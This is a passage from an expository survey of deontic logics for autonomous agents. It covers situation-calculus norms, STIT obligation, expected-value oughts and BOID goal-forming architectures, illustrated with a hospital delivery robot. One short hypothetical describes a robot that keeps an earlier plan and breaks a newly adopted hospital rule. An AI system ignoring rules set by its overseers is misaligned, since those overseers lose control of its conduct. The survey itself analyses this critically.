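PDeL marks outcomes as violations but has no procedure for choosing among plans that all contain a violation. Claßen and Delgrande add such a procedure to the situation calculus, a logic of action and change widely used in AI. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the history s extended by action a. Two different histories are different situations even if the robot ends up in the same place, so the history still includes the robot's entry into the ward after it leaves.

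Programs in the language GOLOG describe sets of possible executions. Claßen and Delgrande allow tests, sequences and choices, and add joint actions and a limited negation, in which not doing δ means performing exactly one action that δ doesn't allow. They also let an action have "aspects", such as doing it gently, which solves the problem of expressing "enter quietly". A norm is a rule δ ⇒ γ, which means "if the agent is committed to δ, it ought to do γ".

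If we treat each of the robot's four options as a single action, the rules rank executions in three stages. Actions that comply with N1, N2 and N3 together get rank 0, and the detour with the chime on is the only one. N3 is "exceptional", because no way of entering the ward complies with all three rules. The second stage keeps only the exceptional rules, here N3, and gives rank 1 to the remaining actions that comply with them. N3 is no longer exceptional at this stage, so no rules remain for the third, and all remaining actions get rank 2.

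| Option | Rank |
|---|---|
| Detour, chime on | 0 |
| Detour, chime off | 1 |
| Ward, chime off | 1 |
| Ward, chime on | 2 |

The procedure treats the two middle options as equally bad, whereas in the preference semantics N1 to N3 did not determine their order. A hospital would probably mind an intrusion more than a silent robot in a corridor. Claßen and Delgrande's result for Chisholm's case contains a similar tie, since failing to tell the neighbours gets rank 1 whether or not the agent then helps them.

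From the ranking the robot can derive what it ought to do and what it may still do, given a program δ that it is considering:

- γ is obligatory given δ if the executions of γ are exactly the best executions of δ.
- γ is permitted given δ if every execution of γ is among the best executions of δ.

If δ is "enter the ward", crossing with the chime off is obligatory. Ross's paradox does not arise, because "mail or burn" includes executions that are not among the best. Permission to do either of two things implies permission to do each. However, requiring exactly the best executions has a drawback. Taking the detour with the chime on is obligatory overall, but having the chime on is not, since the robot could also have it on in the ward. This causes the same difficulty for a compliance monitor as in Parent and van der Torre's system.

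The choice of δ also settles the robot's main conflict. If δ allows all four options, the robot ought to take the detour and deliver late. If δ ends with the test "delivered by noon?", only the ward routes remain, and the robot ought to cross quietly. The system finds the least bad way to carry out a program, but someone else has to decide whether the program requires delivery by noon.

### Giving the ranking to a planner

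Claßen and Delgrande compile the ranking into the robot's ordinary theory of action, so that a standard planner can use it. A number called *ideal* starts at 0 and grows with each action:

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

With only N1 and N3, *bad* is 2 for entering noisily, 1 for entering quietly and 0 for any other action. A planner that minimises the total will choose a quiet crossing, whereas the planner given only the delivery goal left the chime on. Claßen and Delgrande prove that the total matches the ranking when the ranking is the same in every situation, as it is when the rules mention no facts that can change. The rule "Stay out while patients are asleep" does not meet this condition.

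Their rules can also require something before or after an action. "Before" means immediately before, so a robot that mutes its chime at the pharmacy and then walks to the ward door has not complied. Summing ranks is questionable too. It makes two quiet crossings count as much as one noisy one, but the ranks come from the order in which rules became exceptional, and nobody at the hospital chose them to measure harm.

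More seriously, exceptions bring back Horty's asparagus problem. In Claßen and Delgrande's version, one ought not to eat with one's hands, except when eating pizza. Eating pizza with one's hands gets rank 1, so one generally ought not to eat pizza. Similarly, a robot told to keep its chime on except in intensive care would avoid intensive care. Claßen and Delgrande trace the result to the ranking method they use, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal, and suggest replacing it.

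### How much the executing agent explains

Dynamic logic is a logic of programs. Thomason credits its success partly to its model of the agent that executes the program. A program is correct if the state it ends in meets a specification. For example, a parsing program that receives a grammatical sentence should halt with a correct parse.

The robot's norms partly support Thomason. F(enter) and [enter]O(mute) are easy to reconcile once the semantics contains a state before the entry and a state after it, and the derivation of O(leave) depends on what happens if the robot stays put. But the hardest problem in PDeL, the meaning of −α, has no counterpart in ordinary programming, where an instruction specifies what the machine should do and never merely that it should do something else, so a model of execution doesn't supply a theory of refraining. Thomason's historical argument is also not decisive,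 since he grants that the philosophers who debated imperatives had other interests, including metaethics.

He also concedes that carrying out fully explicit instructions is a trivial form of practical reasoning. Claßen and Delgrande's agent does more, because it searches for the execution with the lowest total rank. However, their programs have no loops, which makes them simpler than the ones that made dynamic logic successful. Thomason notes that a standard textbook on dynamic logic opens with a program that uses a loop to compute a greatest common divisor. A robot on its rounds also needs a loop to repeat its deliveries until the trolley is empty.

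## What an agent ought to do when outcomes are uncertain

So far, each of the robot's four options has had exactly one outcome. Suppose now that the detour includes a lift that is sometimes out of order. If the lift works, the robot delivers the medicine by noon without entering the ward. Otherwise, the medicine arrives late. A planner can no longer determine whether the detour will achieve the goal. Meyer's dynamic logic can express that an action may lead to a violation or that it always does, but it doesn't provide a way to decide which risks are worth taking.

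STIT logic does address such choices. It is a logic of agency built on statements that an agent "sees to it that" something is the case. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff first developed it in 1988, and John Horty published the first extensive study of obligation within it in 2001 (van Berkel 2023, *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*).

### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model is a tree of moments that branches only towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way time might unfold. An agent's choice at a moment divides the histories through that moment into non-overlapping sets, and each set is an action. By acting, the agent determines which set the actual history belongs to, but not which history in that set is the actual one. When the robot takes the detour, it rules out the histories in which it enters the ward, but does not determine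 whether the lift works.

Three operators describe what is true at a moment m on a history h:

- □A, "A is settled", is true if A is true on every history through m.
- ◇A, "A is possible", is true if A is true on at least one history through m.
- [α]A, "agent α sees to it that A", is true if A is true on every history in the action that α performs.

Rong and Ding (2025) restate the last clause in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, where an agent sees to it that A by ruling out every history on which A is false. By taking the detour, the robot sees to it that it stays out of the ward, but not that the medicine arrives by noon, even if the lift works and the medicine does arrive by then.

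Choices must satisfy two conditions. An agent's present choice can't separate two histories that divide only later, and every combination of the agents' simultaneous choices must be possible. The second condition, called independence of agents, means that a nurse's choice can't remove any option the robot has at the same moment.

Finally, each history has a real number as its value. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, stress that this is the history's value for the whole group of agents and need not represent anyone's preferences. In the robot example, suppose a punctual delivery without a violation is worth 10, a punctual delivery that involves quietly crossing the ward is worth 5, and a late delivery is worth 0. These values are based on the assumption that the hospital prefers a quiet intrusion to a late dose.

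### The gambling problem

In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. The obvious counterpart in a STIT model is that OA, "it ought to be that A", is true if A is true on all the best histories. "Agent α ought to do A" would then be O[α]A, "it ought to be that α sees to it that A".

Horty's gambling problem, which Pigozzi and van der Torre retell, shows why this translation fails. An agent with five dollars can keep it or gamble it, ending up with ten dollars or nothing. The agent gambles in the best history, which has a value of 10, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But we wouldn't conclude that the agent ought to gamble without knowing the odds. Even the preference for gambling may depend on how adventurous or cautious a person is.

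The robot's choice has the same structure. The detour is worth 10 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't, while the ward is worth 5. It ought to be that the robot takes the detour, because in the best history it takes the detour and the lift works. But the robot can't choose whether the lift works, so an engineer who used this as an instruction could send urgent medicine to a broken lift.

### Ranking actions by dominance

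Horty's remedy is to rank actions instead of single histories. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, sets out the definitions, which start from a comparison between sets of histories:

Z ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in Z and every h′ in Y.

Let a state S be the set of histories compatible with one combination of choices by all the other agents. Then for two actions K and K′ of agent α:

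- K ⪯ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S.
- K ≺ K′, "K′ strictly dominates K", if and only if K ⪯ K′ but not K′ ⪯ K.
- An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it.
- ⊙[α]A, "α ought to see to it that A", is true if and only if every optimal action guarantees A.

In the gambling problem there are no other agents, so S contains all the histories. Neither action dominates the other, because gambling yields either 10 or 0 and keeping the money yields 5. Both actions are therefore optimal, and the agent has no obligation either way. The same holds for the robot. If the hospital instead preferred a late dose to an intrusion, the detour would be worth 10 or 5 and going through the ward would be worth 0. The detour would then dominate, so the robot ought to take it however unreliable the lift is.

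The result can depend on whether the modeller treats an uncertain event as chance or as somebody's choice. Suppose the robot can leave at once or wait a minute, and the corridor may be clear or busy. Leaving at once is worth 10 if the corridor is clear and 4 if it is busy, while waiting is worth 8 and 2 respectively. If the traffic is due to chance, neither action dominates, because waiting with a clear corridor (8) is better than leaving at once with a busy one (4). If the traffic results from other people's choices, the definition requires comparing 10 with 8 and 4 with 2, so the robot ought to leave at once. The second model is clearly better, but it can be used only because the traffic doesn't depend on when the robot leaves.

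There is also a conditional ought, ⊙([α]A / B). To evaluate it, one discards the actions incompatible with B and compares the rest only on histories where B is true. This handles N3 much as the preference semantics did, but with histories in place of worlds.

### Two drivers

In Horty's driving example, two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road. They have no time to communicate, and each must either swerve or continue. They can swerve in only one direction. If exactly one of them swerves, they avoid a collision and the history has value 1. If both swerve or both continue, they collide and the history has value 0.

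For the first driver, swerving is better if the other continues, and continuing is better if the other swerves. Neither action dominates, so neither is what the driver ought to do. Horty contrasts this account with an "orthodox" ought, which takes the other driver's actual choice as given. Under the orthodox ought, if both drivers continue and crash, the first ought to have swerved, and if both swerve and crash, the first ought to have continued.

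The orthodox ought is backward-looking, so the driver can truthfully say from a hospital bed, "I ought to have swerved". The dominance ought is forward-looking, and according to Horty a driver who regrets the choice is not to blame for it, since either choice could have led to a collision. This difference is an instance of moral luck, the influence of external factors on how we judge people.

A hospital would need both kinds of ought. If two robots collide in a corridor, an investigator can use the orthodox ought to work out what would have prevented the collision. A robot can't use that ought to choose an action, because it doesn't yet know which history it is on. It would also be unfair to count the collision as disobedience merely because the investigator can now identify a better action.

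### Professor Procrastinate

In the drivers' case, the uncertainty comes from somebody else. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, it comes from the agent's own later choices. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person to do it. He could accept and then write the review. If he accepted, though, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him. Horty gives the four histories these values:

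| | Writes the review | Doesn't write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If he declines, a less competent reviewer takes over, and a review that he writes anyway is a waste of his time.

Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome. *Strategic Oughts* (Horty 2001) analyses the dispute using strategies, which assign an available action to each of several moments. A "field" specifies which moments the agent's deliberation covers. If the field includes the later choice about writing, the best strategy is to accept and write, so Procrastinate ought to accept. If it includes only the present moment, accepting is worth 10 or 0 and declining is worth 4 or 5. Neither option dominates the other, so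 he is no longer obliged to accept.

This second result is weaker than the actualist conclusion that he ought to decline. Horty points out that Procrastinate isn't really gambling on his later choice, since by assumption he will not write the review. The conditional ought comes closer to actualism. In the histories in which he doesn't write the review, accepting is worth 0 and declining 5, so he ought to decline given that he doesn't write it. To reach the unconditional conclusion, the actualist has to treat Procrastinate's future failure to write the review as a fact.

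Following possibilism would predictably lead Procrastinate to the worst result, while actualism excuses him from a task he could perform because he is too lazy to do it. The same problem arises when the robot plans to enter the ward and mute its chime at the door. Suppose the hospital prefers a quiet crossing to the detour, and the detour to a noisy crossing. If the planner that chooses the route also controls the chime, it should treat muting as an option, and a prediction that it will not mute would be a poor reason to avoid the ward. If a separate, unreliable component controls the chime, the planner should predict what that component will do, and may have to take the detour.

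Deadlines limit a different kind of procrastination. Someone who ought to visit a relative and always intends to go next week never clearly violates the obligation, so Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest that obligations to act should come with deadlines. Rong and Ding add operators for "next" and "until" to STIT so that it can express, for example, a duty to pay interest on a loan until the loan is repaid.

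### Ought implies can

Horty's logic implies a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", because if every optimal action guarantees A, then some available action guarantees A. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) distinguishes ten versions from the philosophical literature. In the table, Oᵢp means "it ought to be the case for agent i that p", and each row gives a condition that Oᵢp would have to imply.

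| Reading | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬Oᵢ¬p | The opposite isn't also obligatory |
| Actual possibility | ◇p | p can still come about |
| Ability | ◇[i]p | i has a choice that guarantees p |
| Violability | ◇¬p | p can still fail to come about |
| Refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]p | i can refrain from seeing to it that p |
| Opportunity | ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | p is still open either way |
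| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | i can guarantee p, and p could fail |
| Control | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p | i can guarantee p and can guarantee its opposite |
| Normatively can | Oᵢ◇p | It ought to be possible that p |
| Normatively able | Oᵢ◇[i]p | i ought to be able to guarantee p |

Horty's logic implies the ability reading, so an agent has no obligation to bring about a result it can't guarantee. Suppose the hospital closes the ward, so the robot can only take the detour or stay put. Taking the detour is worth 10 or 0 and staying is worth 0, so the robot ought to take the detour. But it has no obligation to deliver the medicine by noon, because it can't guarantee that the lift works. For the same reason, neither of the two drivers has an obligation to see to it that they avoid a collision. This seems right if an obligation is meant to guide action, but odd if it is a standard by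 which the hospital judges the result. Under the actual-possibility reading, the obligation to deliver by noon could remain, since the lift may work.

In another respect, the ability reading is too lenient. It allows obligations to bring about what is already settled, because every action guarantees what is settled. Once the robot has entered the ward, Horty's logic implies that it ought to have entered, much as the preference semantics did. The violability reading rules out such obligations, as well as obligations to make tautologies true.

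The two normative readings instead imply that the task ought to be possible, and they don't release the robot when it becomes impossible. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka favoured a weakened principle of this kind, while E. J. Lemmon doubted even the first reading because moral dilemmas seem to impose contradictory obligations. Van Berkel and Lyon construct a proof system for each of the ten readings to determine which imply which others, but don't choose among them. For a planner, the "ability and opportunity" reading seems the most useful, because it leaves only obligations that the robot's choice can affect. An auditor also needs the obligation that held before the robot entered, which a STIT model can supply because the earlier moment is still on the same history.

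### The Miners' Puzzle

Dominance avoids the mistake of recommending every gamble with a good best case, but it often fails to recommend anything. In the Miners' Puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the shaft the miners are in saves all ten, and blocking the other kills them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner dies.

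| Action | Saved if in A | Saved if in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think the rescuers should block neither shaft. Dominance doesn't support this conclusion, because each action is better than each of the others in at least one of the two cases. Under dominance, all three actions are therefore optimal, and the rescuers have no obligation to choose any particular one. If the two cases are equally likely, blocking neither has the highest expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability.

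The puzzle also shows how reasoning by cases can mislead. Given that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and given that the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it may seem to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, and basic output in input/output logic yields this conclusion from the two norms. Such reasoning helped when the robot knew only that it was in one of two wards that both required silence, because silence complied with both norms. But the rescuers have no single action that complies in both cases. Their best option is to block neither shaft, even though in each case it would be better to block the shaft the miners are in.

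Ramírez Abarca and Broersen build expected value into STIT. They illustrate it with an anaesthetist whose patient needs surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has an empty stomach, and the chart wrongly indicates that he has not eaten. Giving it is worth 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if it isn't, while withholding it is worth 0. Three oughts then come apart:

- Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has in fact eaten.
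- Going by dominance over everything compatible with what she knows, she has no obligation either way.
- Going by expected value, she ought to give it, since she thinks it much more likely that his stomach is empty.

The patient dies, but the third ought supports excusing her, because she acted well on a justified belief.

Unlike dominance, expected value depends on how large the differences in value are. With the values above, she ought to give the anaesthetic whenever she thinks an empty stomach is more likely than not, which no hospital would accept. If a death is worth −100, she has to be about 99 per cent sure. For the robot, the detour has an expected value of 10 times the probability that the lift works, so the robot should take it if that probability is above one half. Raising the value of a quiet crossing from 5 to 8 moves the threshold to 80 per cent, although the order of the outcomes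 stays the same.

### Deontic Action Model Logic

*From Actions to Obligations*, by Giorgio Cignarale, derives the obligation to block neither shaft in a different framework, Deontic Action Model Logic. This logic extends a logic of knowledge in which agents' information changes as they act. A model consists of possible worlds, a relation Rᵢ for each agent i that links worlds the agent can't tell apart, a valuation, and a function f that rates each world's desirability with a natural number.

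For the miners there are six worlds. In each, the miners are in A or in B, and 10, 9 or 0 of them survive. The number of survivors is also the world's desirability. The derivation has four steps:

1. An action model lists the available actions and gives each a precondition. For blocking A, it is "in A and 10 survive, or in B and 0 survive". For blocking neither, it is "9 survive".
2. The product update pairs each world with every action whose precondition is true there. This leaves a separate group of worlds for each action: two worlds worth 10 and 0 for blocking A, two worth 0 and 10 for blocking B, and two worth 9 for blocking neither.
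3. The expected deontic value of an action is the sum of f(w) × 1/n over the n worlds that the agent considers possible after the action. The results are 5, 5 and 9.
4. Oᵢ(α|φ), "agent i ought to do α under condition φ", is true if φ is true after α and no other available action has a higher expected value. With a tautology as the condition, the agent ought to block neither shaft.

The "precondition" in step 1 also specifies what the action can lead to. The update sorts outcomes that the modeller has already listed, without changing any facts. A planner would instead compute the outcomes from the action's effects.

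The condition φ is also weaker than the condition in an ordinary conditional obligation. It has to be true after the action, but it doesn't change which worlds are included in the average. So at a world where the miners are in A and nine survive, the formula for "block neither, under the condition that they are in A" is true, even though anyone who knew they were in A would block A. The obligation to block A follows only after the agent learns that the miners are there.

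Cignarale's second example shows how new information can change what an agent ought to do. Alice must give a patient one of two drugs. The first cures almost everyone without a certain allergy and nobody with it, while the second works in 40 per cent of cases either way. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the first drug's expected value falls to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

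Both examples assume that all the worlds an agent considers possible are equally likely. If the rescuers were more than 90 per cent sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would save more than nine on average, and they ought to do that instead. Cignarale plans to add explicit probabilities. Without them, an obligation can depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Suppose Alice's model distinguishes a mild allergy from a severe one, and the first drug fails with both. The drug now fails in two of the three worlds, so its average falls to about 33 and she ought to give the second, although she has learned nothing about the patient.

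Ties between the best actions produce conflicting obligations. If the rescuers couldn't leave both shafts open, blocking A and blocking B would each have an expected value of 5, and the rescuers would be obliged to do each, though they can't do both. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic gives better guidance. In it, an agent ought to bring about only what all the best actions guarantee, so the rescuers would only be obliged to block one shaft or the other.

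One of the paper's axioms for the logic needs a correction. Under this axiom, Oᵢ(α|¬φ) holds exactly when the precondition of α is true and Oᵢ(α|φ) is false. Since blocking A doesn't have the highest expected value, Oᵢ(block A|φ) is false for every φ. The axiom would then make blocking A obligatory wherever that action's precondition is true, which contradicts the definition in step 4. Adding to the right-hand side the requirement that α have the highest expected value fixes the axiom.

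### From judging actions to choosing them

Thomason calls the connections between STIT and practical reasoning "tenuous" and says little more. His complaint has some basis, because an action in STIT is a set of histories, with no preconditions or effects for a planner to search through. Whoever draws the tree must already know what each action could lead to, so a robot can't discover the route through the ward by reasoning in STIT.

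Researchers have nevertheless applied STIT to machines. Shea-Blymyer proposes using Horty's logic for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, with one language for both a system's mission and the norms that constrain it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen want to use proof systems like theirs to test the ethical behaviour of AI. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a version of STIT with expected values to state obligations for agents that learn how to act.

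Most of these applications check or constrain behaviour that some other method produces, so they don't refute Thomason's point about finding means. But he also counts choosing among actions as practical reasoning, and STIT is more useful for that than he allows. The gambling problem exposes a mistake that a designer could easily build into a robot, and Procrastinate's case raises a question that anyone designing a planner with unreliable components has to answer.

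Computation is a practical obstacle to using these logics. Shea-Blymyer reports that some STIT logics for several agents are undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable. Rong and Ding prove that their logic, which covers time, obligation and several agents, is decidable, but deciding satisfiability for a closely related logic can take doubly exponential time. A designer with a finite model of the robot's options may only need to check formulas in that model, which is usually much easier than deciding whether any model satisfies them.

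Rong and Ding also use no values. At each moment, their models label some of an agent's possible actions as allowed, and the agent ought to perform one of these. This is closer to how a hospital writes its rules, since N1 forbids entering the ward without assigning a number to an intrusion. But it leaves the robot with no way to weigh a late dose against a broken rule. Horty's models allow this comparison, but only because someone has already assigned a value of 5 to a quiet crossing and 0 to a late delivery.

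## Forming goals when desires and obligations conflict

In the models so far, someone else has decided what the robot should aim for. The nurse's order gives the planner its goal, and the modeller assigns values to the histories in a STIT tree. People deliberate more flexibly. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010) describes someone who plans a holiday, discovers that the itinerary costs too much and involves too much travelling, and decides to visit fewer places. An ordinary planner can't do this because it can't judge a goal unworthy and discard it. A robot that forms its own goals could address its predicament earlier, by deciding whether to aim for delivery by noon at all.

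### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design for such agents is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on intention, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed into an agent architecture in 1991. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes its reasoning cycle. The agent revises its beliefs based on what it perceives, generates desires from its beliefs and existing intentions, and filters out the desires it can't achieve. The remaining desires become intentions, which determine its plans. The adopted intentions must be consistent with one another, even when the agent's desires conflict.

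Intentions also constrain later planning. Lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe three roles for them: the agent looks for a way to carry out an intention, rejects later intentions that conflict with it, and tracks whether it is succeeding. For example, someone who intends to catch a plane can't also intend to take a nap. Likewise, a robot that has settled on the detour should turn down a second delivery that requires it to be back at the pharmacy by noon, and it needn't compare the routes again at every corner. However, it risks following a plan that is no longer the best one.

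Designs differ in where they enforce consistency. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) deliberately lets an agent have incompatible intentions before it commits, and relies on a separate reasoner to detect the conflict. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the belief-desire-intention model to generative AI agents, treating plans and queued tool calls as intentions. The generative model may draft a plan, but the surrounding architecture adopts, monitors and revises it according to explicit rules.

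The basic BDI model has no component for obligations and leaves the programmer to decide how to filter desires into intentions. Wassel and Thomason say in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals* that research on planning agents has paid relatively little attention to how an agent gets from raw desires to reasonable goals. Designers who do include this step usually write it as a procedure, which leaves no logical account of why one desire became a goal and another didn't.

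### Thomason's hiker

Thomason's own attempt at such a logic distinguishes wishes, which may be impractical or conflict with one another, from wants, which are the wishes that remain after deliberation. He represents both beliefs and desires as default rules of the form a ↪ x, which means "given a, conclude x unless something rules it out". An extension is a consistent set of conclusions reached by applying these rules until no more apply.

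In Thomason's example, a hiker believes that it will rain and that he will get wet if it does, but he wants to stay dry. If this desire could override his beliefs, he would conclude that he will stay dry because he wants to. Thomason therefore gives beliefs priority over desires, so the hiker gets wet in the only extension.

Suppose the hiker would also like to change into dry clothes if he gets wet. He would have to walk home to do so, which would add two hours to his walk, and he would rather avoid that too. There are now two extensions, one in which he gets dry and walks the extra two hours, and another in which he stays wet and avoids the longer walk. The logic doesn't determine which he should choose, and Thomason thinks we shouldn't expect a logic to do that. He also concedes that he has no satisfactory semantics for the system and judges it mainly by its results on examples. The logic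 therefore formalises only part of the step from wishes to wants. It can reject a wish that conflicts with the agent's beliefs and sort the others into consistent sets, but it gives no basis for preferring one set to another.

### Adding obligations and intentions

Thomason first published this logic in 2000. A year later, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, extended the approach to four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of conditional rules, and the agent calculates an extension as follows:

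1. Start with a set E that contains the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a ↪ x is applicable if a follows from E and neither x nor ¬x does.
3. Apply the applicable rule with the highest priority by adding x to E, together with everything that then follows logically.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule is applicable.

The condition that x must not already follow from E comes from *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002). Without it, the highest-ranked rule would remain applicable after its first use, so no other rule would ever be applied.

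The final E goes to a planner, which looks for actions that achieve it. Belief rules normally have the highest priority, so whenever the agent applies an obligation, intention or desire, it works out the consequences before applying another.

With g again for delivery by noon, w for entering the ward and c for the chime being on, the robot's rules are:

| Component | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
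| Beliefs | B1: g ↪ w | Delivery by noon requires the ward |
| Beliefs | B2: ¬w ↪ ¬g | Staying out means no delivery by noon |
| Obligations | O1: ⊤ ↪ ¬w | N1 |
| Obligations | O2: ¬w ↪ c | N2 |
| Obligations | O3: w ↪ ¬c | N3 |
| Desires | D1: ⊤ ↪ g | The robot wants to deliver by noon |

Suppose there are no relevant observations or earlier intentions. The outcome then depends on whether obligations or desires come next after beliefs:

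| Step | Obligations before desires | Desires before obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 adds ¬w | D1 adds g |
| 2 | B2 adds ¬g | B1 adds w |
| 3 | O2 adds c | O3 adds ¬c |
| Blocked rule | D1 | O1 |
| Result | Detour, chime on | Ward, chime off |

These are the robot's two serious options. Neither order sends it through the ward with its chime on, which the planner without norms did, because O3 becomes applicable as soon as the robot derives that it will enter. This result requires the propositions to describe the planned course of action rather than the present moment. The chime is on at 11:50, and if c were among the observations, it would block O3 permanently. A realistic version needs separate propositions for whether the chime is on now and whether it is on in the ward.

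### A missing belief rule

B1 and B2 would be equivalent as ordinary if-then sentences, but a default rule can be applied in only one direction. If the designer leaves out B2, the robot that puts obligations first still derives ¬w and c. Nothing contradicts its desire, so D1 adds g. B1 would then add w, but ¬w blocks it. The robot's resulting goals are to stay out of the ward, keep its chime on and deliver by noon, and none of its four options achieves all three.

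The robot does this even though its beliefs take priority over its desires. Priority helps only when a belief rule yields the opposite of what the agent wants. Dastani and van der Torre's example includes a rule for each direction. An agent is going to a conference in Washington, where no cheap rooms are near the site. The agent uses one rule to infer that a cheap room isn't close, and the other to infer that a close room isn't cheap. The designer could instead add g → w to the observations as an ordinary if-then sentence, since ¬g would then follow logically from ¬w. This is suitable only if the connection is certain. It also wouldn't work in the Prolog prototype that Broersen and colleagues built, which stores an extension as a list of simple facts and their negations.

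### Types of agent

Six of the 24 possible rankings of the four components put beliefs first. Broersen and colleagues call agents with these rankings realistic. A realistic agent is social if its obligations override its desires and selfish if the reverse is true. In the 2001 paper, a realistic agent is stable if its intentions override both its desires and its obligations, whereas Dastani and van der Torre require only that intentions override desires.

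The position of intentions in the priority order matters when the robot has settled on a route. The next table gives the result for each order, with the four letters listed from highest to lowest priority. The robot's chime is off when it goes through the ward and on when it takes the detour.

| Order | No earlier intention | Already intends the ward | Already intends the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
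| BOID or BODI (social) | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| BIOD (social) | Detour | Ward | Detour |
| BIDO (selfish) | Ward | Ward | Detour |
| BDIO or BDOI (selfish) | Ward | Ward | Ward |

A social robot of type BIOD can thus break N1 because it formed its plan before the hospital adopted the rule. Broersen and colleagues accept this result except when something prompts the agent to reconsider. A hospital would presumably want every new rule to prompt the robot to reconsider.

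Ranking whole components is also crude because it puts every obligation above every desire, or the reverse. A robot that respects N1 would therefore also let an urgent patient wait rather than break a rule about where to park. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing components into smaller ones with their own priorities. At the extreme, each rule gets its own rank, and we can no longer predict much about an agent's behavior from the label "social".

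Components or rules can also share a rank, in which case the calculation branches. If obligations and desires rank equally, the robot gets two extensions, one for each of its serious options. Broersen and colleagues insist on completing the extensions before choosing between them, and illustrate why with an example from Frank Dignum and others. Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he ought to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. This duty arises only once Al has decided against Bob's task, but it should influence his decision, because the task may be trivial while failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. If Al compared only the two promises, he would overlook this duty. Once the extensions are complete, another component selects one, and if the planner can't find a workable plan for it, the component sends the next best. Broersen and colleagues list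 several selection methods, including choosing at random or taking the extension with the most desires, but acknowledge that all of them have drawbacks.

### Anticipating what an action requires

Putting beliefs first doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. In one of Thomason's examples, someone wants a decaf coffee and believes that they can have one only if decaf is available. Rules for the desire and the belief let them derive that they will have decaf and therefore that it is available. B1 has the same form, but the robot can make w true by entering the ward. If the ward were closed and delivery by noon required a working lift, the same reasoning would lead the robot to conclude that the lift works.

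Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, trace the problem to the direction of the rules. The original rules start from facts, while desires and obligations concern states that the agent hopes to bring about. Their extension therefore adds rules that run backwards, of the form "in order to achieve q, p". The agent reasons in two stages:

1. It applies its ordinary belief and intention rules to its observations. Desires and obligations affect this stage only through intentions the agent formed earlier.
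2. It starts from a purpose and follows the backward rules to the actions and conditions the purpose requires. It rejects chains that conflict with its firm beliefs or with higher priorities, and then revises its intentions.

In the second stage, the robot reasons from delivery by noon to a working lift. It adopts the conditional intention to deliver by noon if the lift is working, without inferring that the lift works. If it firmly believes that the lift is broken, it adopts an intention not to aim for noon under that condition.

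The backward rules can also explain a priority. In an example adapted from Horty, an agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch sees a child drowning. The original architecture could directly rank the rule about helping above the rule about promises. Pandžić and colleagues instead connect helping with saving a life and lunch with keeping promises, and rank the two purposes. The agent then adopts an intention to help and reduces the priority of its earlier intention to meet the friend to zero. In the hospital, the corresponding purposes would be treating one patient and letting others sleep. Staff may find these easier to discuss than the relative rank of O1 and D1, but somebody still has to rank them.

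Contrary-to-duty norms fit less naturally into this scheme, because a backward obligation rule links an action to its purpose and not to the circumstance that triggers it. In the rescue example, the child's drowning is a precondition of helping. Treating N3 the same way would make entering the ward a precondition of muting the chime, although the robot can mute it anywhere.

### Goals as preferred outcomes

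BOID treats desires and intentions as separate inputs. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive both from a single kind of rule, which lists acceptable outcomes in order of preference. In their example, Alice would like to visit John on Saturday, or failing that her parents, or failing that watch a film at home:

saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

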